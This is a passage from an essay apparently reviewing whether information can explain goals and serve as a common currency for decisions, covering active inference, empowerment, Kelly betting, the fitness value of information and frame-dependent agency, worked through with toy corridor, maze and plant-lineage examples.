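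*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, offers a defence that relies less on the content of the prior. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will leave the room to gain information, as in the example of the lamp in the corridor, even if this increases its prediction errors for a while. However, the attraction of information fades as the agent learns, and Sun and Firestone observe that people reread poems they know well and that terminally ill patients take exciting trips. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, not as directly testable itself.

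Some agents would really go to the dark room, so the problem is more than a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers whatever transitions its model predicts most confidently. This agent would stay in the part of its world it already knows, and the remedy is to adjust a parameter that scales the preferences. Friston's reply works for organisms whose expectations come from living outside dark rooms. They leave because of what is already in their prior, so explaining where their goals come from requires explaining where the prior comes from.

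Van de Cruys and colleagues largely accept this division. Once someone has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, they write, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. That is a testable claim about how an organism pursues its goals and acquires further ones. Klein, a philosopher who commented on the exchange, argues that a theory of the brain should not only fit behaviour but also describe how motivation works within the brain's limits on space, speed and energy.

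### Variety under constraints

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that active inference, empowerment and the newer maximum occupancy principle belong to one family, even though empowerment, unlike active inference, needs no preferred observations. In each case, the agent keeps something as varied as it can, subject to a constraint. Kiefer mentions artificial curiosity but doesn't work out how it fits, and doesn't include predictive information in the comparison.

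Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, so the agent seeks varied observations, but only as far as its actions control them. In active inference, the agent's beliefs about hidden states stay as spread out as the evidence allows. A version called generalised free energy treats the policy as one more unknown to infer, and subtracts the entropy of the agent's distribution over policies from the average G. The agent therefore also keeps its choice of policy as open as its preferences permit.

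An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle tries to maximise the expected sum, discounted for delay, of

α · H(A|s) + β · H(S′|s,a)

H(A|s) is the variety of the agent's actions in a state, H(S′|s,a) is the unpredictability of what follows, and α and β are weights. The formula has no explicit constraint. Its proponents regard rewards as means of staying alive, and staying alive as a means of continuing to explore. Their experiments mostly set β to 0, so that only the variety of actions counted. In the corridor, such an agent can have 1.585 bits of action entropy in any cell, so it prefers none of them. If cell 1 is a trap where the agent has no choice of action, its action entropy there stays at 0 forever, and it learns to avoid that cell.

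Kiefer objects that this works only because the model treats death as a state where nothing varies. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its parts disperse, which increases entropy. If the trap instead scattered the agent's parts among 1,000 equally likely arrangements at every step, it would be worth 9.97 bits per step with α and β both equal to 1, and the agent would go straight to it. Kiefer concludes that the principle has a hidden constraint, which is that there must be an agent, distinct from its environment and with a repertoire of actions, and that this agent must continue to exist.

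Kiefer cites a 2021 result that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky, meaning their predicted observations are equally far from the preferred ones. The two can still give different results. With flat preferences in the corridor, every path has the same expected free energy and the agent has the same number of action sequences in every cell, but two-step empowerment is highest in the centre.

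Kiefer also tries to derive a drive to reduce uncertainty from empowerment alone. The derivation equates the mutual information between policy and observation with the entropy of the policy minus the entropy of the observation given the policy, but the two aren't equal in general. For an agent in cell 1 that chooses among its three actions with equal probability, this formula gives 1.585 bits, but the correct value is 0.92 bits. The family resemblance follows from the definitions, so it doesn't depend on this step.

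The three accounts still differ in their constraints. Active inference requires the agent's observations to fit its model, which includes its preferences. Empowerment requires outcomes to be controllable but doesn't favour any of them. When β is positive, maximum occupancy values variety even if the agent doesn't control it. A negative β makes the principle approximate empowerment, but in the corridor it would still count "left" and "stay" as different in cell 1, where they have the same effect.

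### Control as a by-product

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin et al., 2026), which Polani and Friston co-wrote, proposes a more practical connection. An agent that explores to reduce its expected free energy should end up with more empowerment without aiming for it.

The paper distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. A person who wrongly thinks a door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment. Both are "potential" empowerment, because they allow the agent any choice of actions. "Actual" empowerment counts only the choices compatible with the agent's preferences. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but wants to score and so has only one real option.

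Wilson and colleagues tested the idea in a T-shaped maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and a cue at the bottom shows which. The agent can go left, right or to the cue. Once it goes left or right, it is trapped there and will observe the same thing whatever it does. It takes two actions but plans only one step ahead. The researchers fixed its beliefs about the effects of its actions to the correct probabilities.

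At the start, "left" and "right" both lead to cheese or shock with even odds, so the agent can't tell their results apart in advance. It effectively has two options, visiting the cue or picking a side, and its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes left or right, its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue, it gains 1 bit of information, so all three actions then have different predictable results and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits. The cue doesn't move the cheese, and the three actions would have had distinct results from the beginning for someone who already knew where the cheese was, so the agent gains control by learning what its actions will do.

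Whether the agent goes to the cue depends on its preferences. Suppose it assigns preferred probabilities of 0.7 to cheese and 0.1 each to the shock and the two possible cue readings. Going straight to one side then has an expected free energy of 1.92 bits, compared with 3.32 − 1 = 2.32 bits for the cue, so the agent is more likely to gamble and end up in the trap. If it instead assigns 0.01 to the shock and 0.79 to cheese, the gamble's expected free energy rises to 3.49 bits and the cue becomes the better choice. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that prefers to see the same thing twice would go into the trap and lose empowerment. Their result therefore shows that minimising free energy can increase empowerment, but not that it always does.

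The result also depends on how one describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position, its reward and the cue separately, which makes 24 possible combinations. Every action then has a distinct result, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating empowerment and information gain only for the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. In the maze, this would mean ignoring position and counting only cheese and shocks, so the agent would need its preferences before anyone could calculate its empowerment.

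## Whether information is a common currency for decisions

Expected free energy combines the information an agent expects to gain with its expected surprise at outcomes it doesn't prefer, both measured in bits. In the T-shaped maze, the 1 bit that the agent could learn from the cue cancelled out 1 bit of surprise at an outcome it didn't prefer. The formula fixes this rate at one for one, but an animal or a person may not trade information for preferred outcomes at that rate, or at any steady rate.

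A common currency lets an agent compare options of different kinds. A shopper can weigh a loaf of bread against a bus ticket because both have a price. This works only if each good has an exchange rate with the currency and a unit of the currency is worth roughly the same from place to place. A voucher that only one bakery accepts may be valuable, but it doesn't help anyone choose between bread and a bus ride.

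Polani (2009) suggested in the position paper *Information: currency of life?* that principles based on Shannon information might complement the few universals biology already has, such as the genetic code and ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells. Calling information a currency can mean several things. The most modest claim is that information is scarce, so organisms have to use it sparingly. A stronger claim is that the amount of information measures how much it is worth. The strongest is that value of any kind, including the value of food or safety, can be stated in bits. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others, since a scarce resource need not be a measure of value.

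### What it costs to process a bit

Polani (2020), in *Information and decision-making*, calls information a central resource for organisms, "akin in importance to energy". There is good evidence that getting and using it is expensive. Nehaniv, Polani and colleagues (2007), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling of Sensory Ecology*, point out that an animal has to build, maintain, operate and carry its sensors. Brains are expensive too. Polani told the Convergent Science Network about an animal that searches for a rock, settles on it for good and then consumes its own brain. (He called it a fish, but the story is usually told of the sea squirt.)

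Physics sets a lower limit on the cost. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory must release at least

k_B · T · ln 2

joules of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, convert this to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at that price it could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits every second. An agent in the corridor needs 1 bit per step to find a goal in the centre. If Landauer's limit were the actual price, no animal would have a reason to save such a bit.

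Neurons use far more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated from measurements in the blowfly's eye that sending one bit takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP at a synapse and between 1 million and 10 million in a light-sensitive cell. One ATP molecule releases roughly 30 times Landauer's minimum, so even the synapse uses about 300,000 times that minimum. *Life's Energy and Information* reports that protein synthesis, by contrast, seems to run fairly close to the limit, though it adds that such estimates depend on what counts as processing a bit.

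These figures support the claim that information is scarce, but they don't give a fixed rate for converting bits to joules, because the energy used per bit varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 within a single eye.

Takahashi and Hayashi found a further difficulty when they tried to define energy efficiency for AI systems. Copying data into blank memory is reversible, so in principle a machine can do it while releasing almost no heat. Erasing the memory for reuse does release heat. A machine supplied with blank memory could therefore seem to learn using almost no energy, because the energy needed for erasing isn't counted. Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that figures in bits per joule are comparable only between systems with the same accounting boundary and the same benchmark. They also keep separate figures for what a system learns about its environment and for its empowerment, rather than combining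 them into a single score.

Polani is also cautious about Landauer's limit. He told the Convergent Science Network that the link between it and cognition becomes "more and more tenuous" with every level of organisation between molecules and behaviour. He warned that he might be entirely wrong, but guessed that each level uses up 99% of the free energy it receives, mostly on administration such as moving nutrients in and waste out.

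His main argument for using less information rests on the brain's limited capacity, not on energy. He imagines twins playing tennis, one of whom learned the game years ago while the other is still learning. The experienced twin needs to think less about each stroke, and so can talk on the phone during the match and still win. A brain that uses fewer bits for one task has more left for other tasks and for emergencies. On this view, using a bit for one task means giving up whatever else the agent could have done with it.

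Organisms can also substitute one source of information for another. Someone on an unfamiliar route may check a map at every corner, while a commuter finds it easier to remember the way. Polani said his group had modelled an agent with this choice, which relied more on its sensor when sensing took little effort and more on its memory otherwise.

### What sensing adds to control

A costly resource is worth having only if it does something for the agent. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much sensing can add to an agent's control over its surroundings. They measure control by how much an action reduces uncertainty about the state of the world, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), where X is the state before the action and X′ the state after it. The theorem is

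ΔH_sensing ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that an agent could achieve without sensing, from any starting distribution. C is the agent's action, and I(X;C) measures how much that action depends on the state X.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can either flip its switch or leave it alone. An agent that can't see the lamp can't change these odds. An agent that sees it correctly 90% of the time has 0.531 bits of information about it. If this agent flips the switch whenever the lamp looks off, the lamp ends up on 90% of the time, and the uncertainty about its state falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. This reduction of 0.531 bits equals the information the agent had about the lamp.

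Polani values this result because it ties the quality of decisions to something measurable. He complained to the Convergent Science Network that artificial intelligence research usually treats decision-making as if it happened in an abstract world without constraints. The interviewer objected that an animal among predators also needs memory, and Polani agreed that adding memory was the natural next step. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also leaves memory, learning and adaptation for later work.

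But an agent can also reduce uncertainty without sensing. In the corridor, an agent that goes right four times without looking ends up in cell 5 wherever it started, because the wall stops it there. This removes all 2.32 bits of uncertainty about its position, though the agent has taken in no information. The amount of uncertainty removed also depends on what an observer chooses to describe. Polani gives the example of a simple robot that pushes all the boxes in a room against the walls. The entropy of the boxes' positions falls while the entropy of the air rises, and the robot hasn't changed.

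More importantly for a theory of value, the theorem concerns how certain an outcome is, not whether it is good. The agent with the unreliable view of the lamp could use the same 0.531 bits to keep the lamp off 90% of the time. An animal could become equally certain of reaching food or of reaching a trap. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem shows that some kinds of control require information, which is a strong reason to call information a resource, but it doesn't determine how valuable that information is.

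### When a bit is worth a bit

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, described a case in which the value of information can be calculated. A gambler receives tips about races over an unreliable private wire before the bets close, and divides all his money among the horses in each race. Kelly showed that the tips can raise the growth rate of the gambler's money by exactly the mutual information between the tips and the results.

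A lineage is in a similar position, because its offspring become the stake in the next generation. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) defines the value of information to a lineage as its growth rate with the information minus its growth rate without it.

Suppose every year is either wet or dry, with equal probability, and every plant in a lineage suits one kind of year. A suited plant leaves two offspring and an unsuited plant leaves none. Without a forecast, the lineage does best by producing half of each kind. Its size then stays constant, so its growth rate, the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies, is 0. Now suppose that the temperature in early spring indicates the kind of year correctly 90% of the time. The best response is to make 90% of the plants suit the year that the cue indicates. The lineage multiplies by 1.8 when the cue is right and by 0.2 when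 it is wrong, so its average growth rate is

0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.531

The cue also provides 0.531 bits of information about the year. The lineage doubles about every 1.9 years because of it.

This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let b(x|y) be the fraction of plants that suit year x when the cue is y, and let o(x) be the number of offspring of a suited plant. The growth rate is

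Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [b(x|y) · o(x)]

The growth rate is highest when the fractions match the true probabilities, b(x|y) = p(x|y), and then equals Σ p(x) · log₂ o(x) − H(X|Y). Without the cue, the best possible rate is the same sum minus H(X). The cue therefore raises the best possible rate by H(X) − H(X|Y), the mutual information between X and Y. The offspring numbers cancel out, so the result would be the same if plants left five offspring in wet years.

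The logarithm comes from compounding. If all the plants followed the cue, the lineage would multiply by 1.8 in an average year instead of 1.64, but it would die out the first time the cue was wrong, so its chance of lasting 50 years would be about 0.5%. A gambler who stakes one dollar on each race and pockets the winnings loses only that dollar when a tip is wrong, so he should always follow the tip. At the same odds, a tip that is right 90% of the time raises his average return from $1 to $1.80, and there is no reason to express that 80-cent gain in bits.

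*The fitness value of information*, by the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann, connects Shannon's measure with the older "value of information" from decision analysis. They found that the two agree exactly in certain cases, and that the entropy of the environment sets an upper limit on what a cue can add to fitness. The conditions matter a great deal, as the table shows by giving growth rates for several versions of the example, all with a cue that provides 0.531 bits.

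| Version of the example | Growth without the cue | Growth with the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuited plants leave no offspring, and all plants receive the same cue | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| As above, but each plant reads the cue separately and makes its own errors | 0 | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Unsuited plants leave 1 offspring, and all receive the same cue | 0.585 | 0.900 | 0.315 |
| Unsuited plants leave 1.9 offspring, and all receive the same cue | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.029 |
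| Unsuited plants leave no offspring, and the cue is about an irrelevant coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain can be larger than the information any one plant has. If the plants err independently, 90% of them are right every year, so the lineage always multiplies by 1.8. A large lineage with independent sensors has almost complete information about the year, although each plant has only 0.531 bits. For this reason, *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* treats variation within a generation separately from variation between generations.

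If everyone receives the same cue, the gain from it can't exceed the information it contains, as Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved for investors in 1988. The gain can be much smaller, because a cue is worth less when the mistakes it helps avoid do less harm.

The plainest objection to measuring value in bits is that information can be irrelevant. A report on a coin toss that is right 90% of the time contains as much information as the spring temperature, but it doesn't help a plant grow. Defenders can correctly reply that Kelly's result is about information on the state that determines reproduction, which doesn't include the coin. But identifying the relevant states requires knowing the payoffs. Bartlett et al. (2025) discuss semantic information, a more general way to exclude the coin. It includes only the information a system needs to continue existing, so continued existence replaces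 the payoffs as the test of relevance.

Even relevant information changes in value as it accumulates. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) calculates how much a small amount of extra information adds to the fitness of self-replicating individuals in a changing environment. The value starts at infinity, falls as the system becomes better informed, and never reaches zero. The same pattern appears in how often an agent picks the right one of two equally likely options. Going from 50% to 60% correct takes 0.03 bits, whereas going from 90% to 100% takes 0.47.

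In *Information and fitness* (2007), Samuel Taylor, Naftali Tishby and William Bialek asked how many bits a cell's internal state must carry about outside conditions for the cell to reach a given average growth rate. This is relevant information with growth as the utility. From experimental data they estimated that reasonable growth requires almost as much information as realistic gene regulation can convey. If so, real cells are limited by how much information they can carry, and not only by the resources they use to carry it. The calculation derives the number of bits from the growth rate, so it doesn't explain the value of growth in terms of information.

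### Stating utility in bits

In *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun look for a formula that translates any utility into information and back, rather than asking what information is worth. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) sets out the assumptions. Only differences in utility matter, so the formula uses the utility gain u(A|B), the change in utility when A becomes true in addition to B. This gain must depend only on P(A|B), the decision-maker's probability of A given B. Gains must add up, so that reaching A and then C is worth the gain from A plus the further gain from C. A more probable event must also be more desirable.

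Only one kind of formula meets these conditions. The probability of two events in succession is the product of their probabilities, while the gain is the sum of their gains. If f turns probabilities into gains, then

f(p · q) = f(p) + f(q)

Suppose an event with a probability of 1/2 has a gain of −α. Two such events in succession have a probability of 1/4, so f(1/4) must be −2α, and in the same way f(1/8) must be −3α. An event with a probability of 0.707 has half the gain of one with a probability of 1/2, because two of them in succession have a probability of 1/2. One can fill in as many points as one likes in this way, and since f always rises with probability, it can't jump about between them. The result is

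u(A|B) = α · log₂ P(A|B)

where α is a positive number that converts bits into units of utility. Read in the other direction, the formula makes the probability of each outcome proportional to 2^(U/α), where U is its utility. Physicists use the same form, called a Gibbs measure, for the probability of finding a system in each of its energy states.

In the earlier example of preferences as expected observations, the agent gave the centre of the corridor a probability of 0.7 and cell 2 a probability of 0.1. Ortega and Braun's formula makes the centre better than cell 2 by α · log₂ 7, or 2.81α. When α is 1, this equals the difference in surprise.

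The account depends on whether "more probable" can stand for "more desirable". It can't if the probabilities describe what the world will do, since a farmer can be 90% sure of a drought without wanting one. Equating the two is more reasonable if the probabilities describe what the agent will choose, because even a careless agent usually chooses the better option more often. But then one has to know the agent's preferences, or watch its choices, before assigning the probabilities, so the formula expresses in bits preferences that something else has determined.

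Observing people's choices isn't quite enough to compare their preferences either, because choices depend only on the ratio of utility to α. If someone picks tea over coffee eight times out of nine, the difference in utility is 3α. This might be a strong preference in a person who chooses carelessly, or a mild one in a person who chooses with care. The comparison also requires a separate way to find α for each person.

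The formula also has the odd consequence that "a free dinner or a broken leg" is at least as desirable as "a free dinner", because it is at least as probable. In ordinary decision theory, its value would lie between the values of a free dinner and a broken leg.

This result makes sense if the event is a menu from which the agent will choose. Adding a broken leg to the menu then does no harm, since the agent can decline it. It also makes sense that no utility gain is ever positive, because every choice closes off part of the menu. The formula handles the button that offers a hundred ways to be tortured better than empowerment does. Empowerment counts each new option in full, but in the formula they add almost nothing, because the agent would almost never choose them. If chance makes the selection, however, a broken leg on the menu is a serious drawback, and the formula gives the wrong answer.

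### Why bits don't add up like joules

Ten joules from one battery and ten from another make twenty joules. Information doesn't add up this way, as Polani acknowledges in the same abstract where he compares it with energy.

Sources of information can be redundant. In the plant example, suppose that each year's weather matches the previous year's 90% of the time, and that seeds carry a trace of last year's weather. For a lineage with no other information, this trace is worth 0.531 bits of growth, the same as the spring temperature. A lineage that uses both gains 0.742 bits rather than 1.062, because the two sources often indicate the same thing. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* distinguishes inherited from acquired information and values each by what a lineage would lose without it. By that measure, each source here is worth only 0.211 bits, and the two values add up to less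 than the 0.742 bits they provide together.

Sources of information can also be useful only in combination, like two switches that together determine whether a lamp is on. In an interview with the Convergent Science Network, Polani gave the example of a snake that combines infrared with ordinary vision before deciding whether something is worth its interest. He added that previously worthless information can suddenly become valuable when other information arrives.

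A defender of the currency can point to the chain rule of information theory, which restores a kind of addition:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The total is the information in the first source plus what the second one adds. For the plants, this is 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742. But each source's share depends on which one is counted first, so neither has a fixed value of its own.

Many ordinary goods, like information, have values that are not additive. A second copy of a newspaper is nearly worthless, and so is a left shoe without the right one. Information can therefore still be treated as a good that organisms need. The lack of additivity is a more serious problem for treating information as money, because money is useful only if a coin is worth the same whatever other coins its owner has.

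### What sets the exchange rate

Methods that trade information against utility need an exchange rate between the two, which earlier sections called β. Ortega and Braun's α expresses the same rate in inverse form, α = ln 2 / β. Neither the axioms nor the definition of mutual information fixes the rate. A designer can set β by hand, which means deciding how much utility a bit is worth.

A limit on the agent's capacity can also determine β, and this may be the best argument that bits can be valued at a common rate. Suppose an agent faces two tasks, each with two equally likely states and a different correct action in each state. Being correct is worth 1 in one task and 10 in the other, and the agent can process only about 0.9 bits in total. It does best by using 0.88 bits on the more valuable task, where it is correct 98% of the time, and 0.03 bits on the other, where it is correct 60% of the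 time. With this split, a little more capacity would add 1.7 units of utility per bit in either task. If the rates differed, the agent could do better by moving capacity from one task to the other. So a single rate applies to both tasks without anyone having to choose it.

The value of a bit depends on the agent's capacity, though. If the agent could process 2 bits, it would be correct every time in both tasks, and a further bit would be worth nothing. Polani's imaginary Olympic door-runners are in roughly this position, since they can devote their whole capacity to one task.

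The calculation also had to start with the values 1 and 10. Unless the rewards of the two tasks are already on one scale, the agent can't tell how to divide its capacity between them. Utility is the currency in this example, and bits are a scarce resource whose value the agent measures in utility.

The interviewer from the Convergent Science Network asked Polani about a harder case: an option that offers 10% more reward but uses 20% more metabolic energy or carries some risk of injury. Polani didn't think there was a single answer. A theory with a common currency would have to provide one, at least for a particular animal in a particular state.

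### Fitness, energy and reward

Energy is one of several candidates for a common currency that are older than information. It is additive, and biologists can measure it in food. Many models of foraging assume that animals maximise the energy they gain per hour. But energy is a poor measure of the value of water, a mate or a safe place to sleep, and even in food, the value of a given amount of energy depends on context.

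Suppose a small bird needs 10 more units of food to survive the night. One patch always provides 8 units, and another provides 16 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both provide 8 on average, but the bird will die if it chooses the reliable patch and has an even chance of living if it gambles. If it needed only 6 units, the reliable patch would be better. In the interview, Polani similarly expected an agent to gamble more when it is in a bad position.

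In 1986 the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued that the common currency for an animal's decisions is fitness, meaning its expected future reproductive success, which depends on the animal's present condition as well as on what it gains. Food, danger and mates all affect fitness, so they can be compared by how much they change it. Fitness also determines how much a unit of energy is worth at any moment. The value of information can be measured in the same way, so the location of tomorrow's food is worth nothing to a bird that will starve tonight. Polani told the Convergent Science Network that exploration is like a company's investment in new markets, and that organisms that are barely surviving don't explore.

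No animal can measure fitness when it makes a decision. The effects of a choice on fitness appear over a lifetime or over generations, but an animal choosing between two patches has to decide at once. Fitness may therefore be the currency of natural selection without being one that animals use to choose.

Reward, in the sense of a single internal scale of value, is available at the moment of choice. In 2012 the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies and found that activity in one region at the front of the brain tracks how much people value different things, such as food and money. This is direct evidence of a common scale, and no one has such evidence for bits. However, a scale that includes whatever people choose between will compare everything almost by definition. It doesn't explain why food gets one value and money another, which informational theories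 were meant to explain.

### Paying to know in advance

If information is one good among others, people and animals should be willing to give up other goods for it, and they are. In an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009), monkeys chose between two targets that led to the same chances of a large or a small drink of water. After one target, a symbol showed which drink was coming, while the symbol after the other was random. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative target, although they couldn't use the information to get more water. Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin later found that monkeys reliably gave up some water to learn the result of a gamble early.

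People also give up money for information they can't use. Daniel Bennett and colleagues (2016) offered 80 participants the chance to pay for early information about a lottery whose outcome they could no longer affect, and the participants gave up considerable sums. A model in which people dislike remaining uncertain for a long time explained their choices well, so they may have been paying to spend less time uncertain rather than to gain a quantity of bits.

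These choices suggest that animals value information even when it has no immediate use, but they may still value it because it is useful in general. Advance notice usually helps animals outside the laboratory, so evolution or experience may have given them a general preference for it that persists even when it doesn't help.

The experiments also suggest a way to test whether the number of bits determines the value of advance information. A gamble with two equally likely results always leaves exactly 1 bit to learn, whether the prize is a drop of water or a full glass. If only the number of bits mattered, a monkey would give up the same amount of water for advance notice in both cases. If it gave up more when the prize was larger, the size of the prize would also matter.

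Recordings from the monkeys' brains show where they might combine the values of information and water. Blanchard and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, while the monkeys weighed information against water. The monkeys combined the two in their choices, but the neurons represented them separately, with no systematic tendency to combine them. In 2024 Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, that signalled the overall value of an offer, including both the water and the information. Intervening there influenced the monkeys' choices.

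## What must be given before information can yield a goal

A monkey can weigh advance notice against water because it already wants the water. The accounts described so far also assume something before the agent has any preferences, and a critic can object that this assumption already contains the goal. The objection clearly holds for relevant information, which requires a utility, and for active inference, which requires preferred observations. Empowerment requires neither, so it is the best test of the objection.

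### A different sensor, a different goal

Suppose the agent in the corridor has its position sensor replaced with one that reports only whether it is in cell 5. In cell 4, only "right" changes the reading, and in cell 5, only "left" does, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit in both cells. In cells 1, 2 and 3, no single action changes the reading, so empowerment is 0.

With the position sensor, the agent preferred the three middle cells to either end. Now it prefers cells 4 and 5, although the walls, the moves and the formula are the same. A sensor for the left end would make it prefer cells 1 and 2. Changing which end the sensor detects thus has much the same effect as moving a reward from one end of the corridor to the other, which reversed the agent's goal. Whoever installs the sensor could therefore choose the agent's goal without specifying a reward.

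Anyone who calculates empowerment also has to choose which parts of the world to describe, which actions the agent has, how to model their effects and how far ahead to look. The table gives empowerment in bits, with one of these choices changed at a time.

| Set-up | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor, three actions, one step ahead | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
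| The sensor reports only whether the agent is in cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The description adds a visible lamp, which the agent switches by pushing against the left wall | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| The agent has no action "left" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent's model wrongly treats "right" as having no effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent looks two steps ahead | 1.585 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.585 |

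Each of these changes alters the agent's preferences. A mistaken model can even make an agent with no influence seem to have some. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) includes a case in which an outside timetable alone determines what happens. Treating the timetable as the agent's choice gives an empowerment of 1 bit, while the correct model gives 0. Tsiokos also counts only the sequences of actions that an agent has the resources to carry out. If each move in the corridor used one unit of energy and the agent had one unit left, looking two steps ahead would add nothing, and cells 2, 3 and 4 would tie again. Tsiokos does not claim that any of this establishes goals.

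The other intrinsic motivations need a similar list of things specified in advance. Predictive information depends on which readings one compares and over what period, and information gain depends on which facts the agent is unsure of. For example, an agent whose model doesn't include the lamp in cell 5 has no reason to go and look at it.

Dependence on the set-up doesn't refute these accounts, however. Physicists can explain a ball's path down a hill even though it depends on the hill's shape and where the ball is released. The test is how much of the goal one could have read off the set-up without doing the calculation. The sensor for cell 5 singles out that cell, so it nearly specifies the goal. The position sensor covers all five cells equally, and the preference for the centre comes from the walls. Similarly, the description of the cart, the pole and the ten pushes doesn't include balancing.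 The last two cases are better evidence that an informational quantity contributes something of its own.

### What the body settles

In Polani's view, nobody has to choose the set-up. He told the Convergent Science Network that the main constraint on an agent's decisions is how its body connects it to the world. Physics and its body determine what the agent can do and what it can perceive afterwards, so a bacterium, for example, doesn't need anyone to pick its receptors.

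This answer works well for an organism's sensors and actions, but less well for its horizon and model. An animal's reaction time and lifespan limit how far ahead it could usefully look, but they don't set an exact number of steps. That number matters in the corridor, where an agent looking two steps ahead prefers the centre and one looking four steps ahead has no preference. The horizon and model are part of how an organism processes information, which Polani's models assume the brain is essentially free to organise. He called this assumption a postulate that may be wrong and said that real brains have further constraints.

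Explaining a goal by the animal's body also raises the question of why the animal has that body. A male moth's antennae are extremely good at detecting the female's scent. Like the sensor for cell 5, they single out the thing the moth will pursue. They do so because moths that found mates left offspring, so the body explains the moth's goal only together with the history that produced that body. Polani seems to accept that empowerment need not explain such goals. He described finding food as a fundamental goal and offered empowerment for situations in which an organism has no goal as clear as eating or escaping from a predator.

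The designer of an artificial agent chooses its camera, its motors and the number of steps. This differs from writing a reward, because the designer may have no idea what the agent will end up preferring, but the designer's choices still help shape those preferences.

A designer could try to avoid choosing the sensor by letting the agent select its own for high empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues did in simulation. This would work in the corridor because, in every cell, the position sensor gives at least as much empowerment as the sensor for cell 5. But someone would still have to supply the candidate sensors. The search would also favour sensors that register any extra detail the agent could affect, including the positions of dust particles.

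### Which variables count

Even when the body is fixed, it can be described in more than one way. When the interviewer suggested that a change in entropy depends on the observer who describes the agent and its environment, Polani agreed, saying that information processing is "always observer-dependent" unless one describes the complete quantum state of everything. He didn't think anyone had dealt satisfactorily with that case yet.

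Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue the same about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They ask how to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent, and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. For example, someone who describes a room by its temperature sees a thermostat steering that temperature towards 20 degrees. Someone who includes the person who set the dial may say that the goal is that person's. A description of the individual molecules contains no target.

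No rule converts empowerment under one sensor into empowerment under another. Speed is relative too, but this is not a problem because someone on a train and someone on the platform can each work out a passenger's speed as the other measures it. In the example, both sensors give cell 5 exactly 1 bit, but the cell ranks lowest under one and highest under the other.

Tsiokos replies that choosing variables and horizons is part of specifying the level at which an agent exists, not an arbitrary addition by an observer. The agent's own sensors are then the natural choice, since a robot's readings don't depend on who is watching. This works well when the sensors are already identified, as in a robot with labelled cables, but in a cell a researcher has to decide which molecules count as sensors and which belong to the surroundings.

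### Two animats

Biologists usually identify a goal by asking what natural selection favoured. Albantakis (2017) uses a simulation in *A Tale of Two Animats* to question whether such a goal belongs to the organism. She and her colleagues evolved artificial organisms, or "animats", that had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each animat could move left or right, and its brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all on-off switches. The brains started without connections and changed by mutation. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

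Saying that such an animat "tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes its behaviour perfectly. But the programmers used that same rule to decide which animats would reproduce, and Albantakis asks whether it corresponds to anything in the animat itself.

An obvious test is to measure how much the animat's internal state reveals about the blocks beyond what its sensors show at that moment. This amount rose during evolution, but it reached only about 0.6 bits even in larger animats with ten hidden elements and a similar task. Albantakis's more basic objection is that a researcher must decide that size and direction are the features that matter before calculating this amount. The result is therefore meaningful to the researcher, but it doesn't establish that the animat uses the information.

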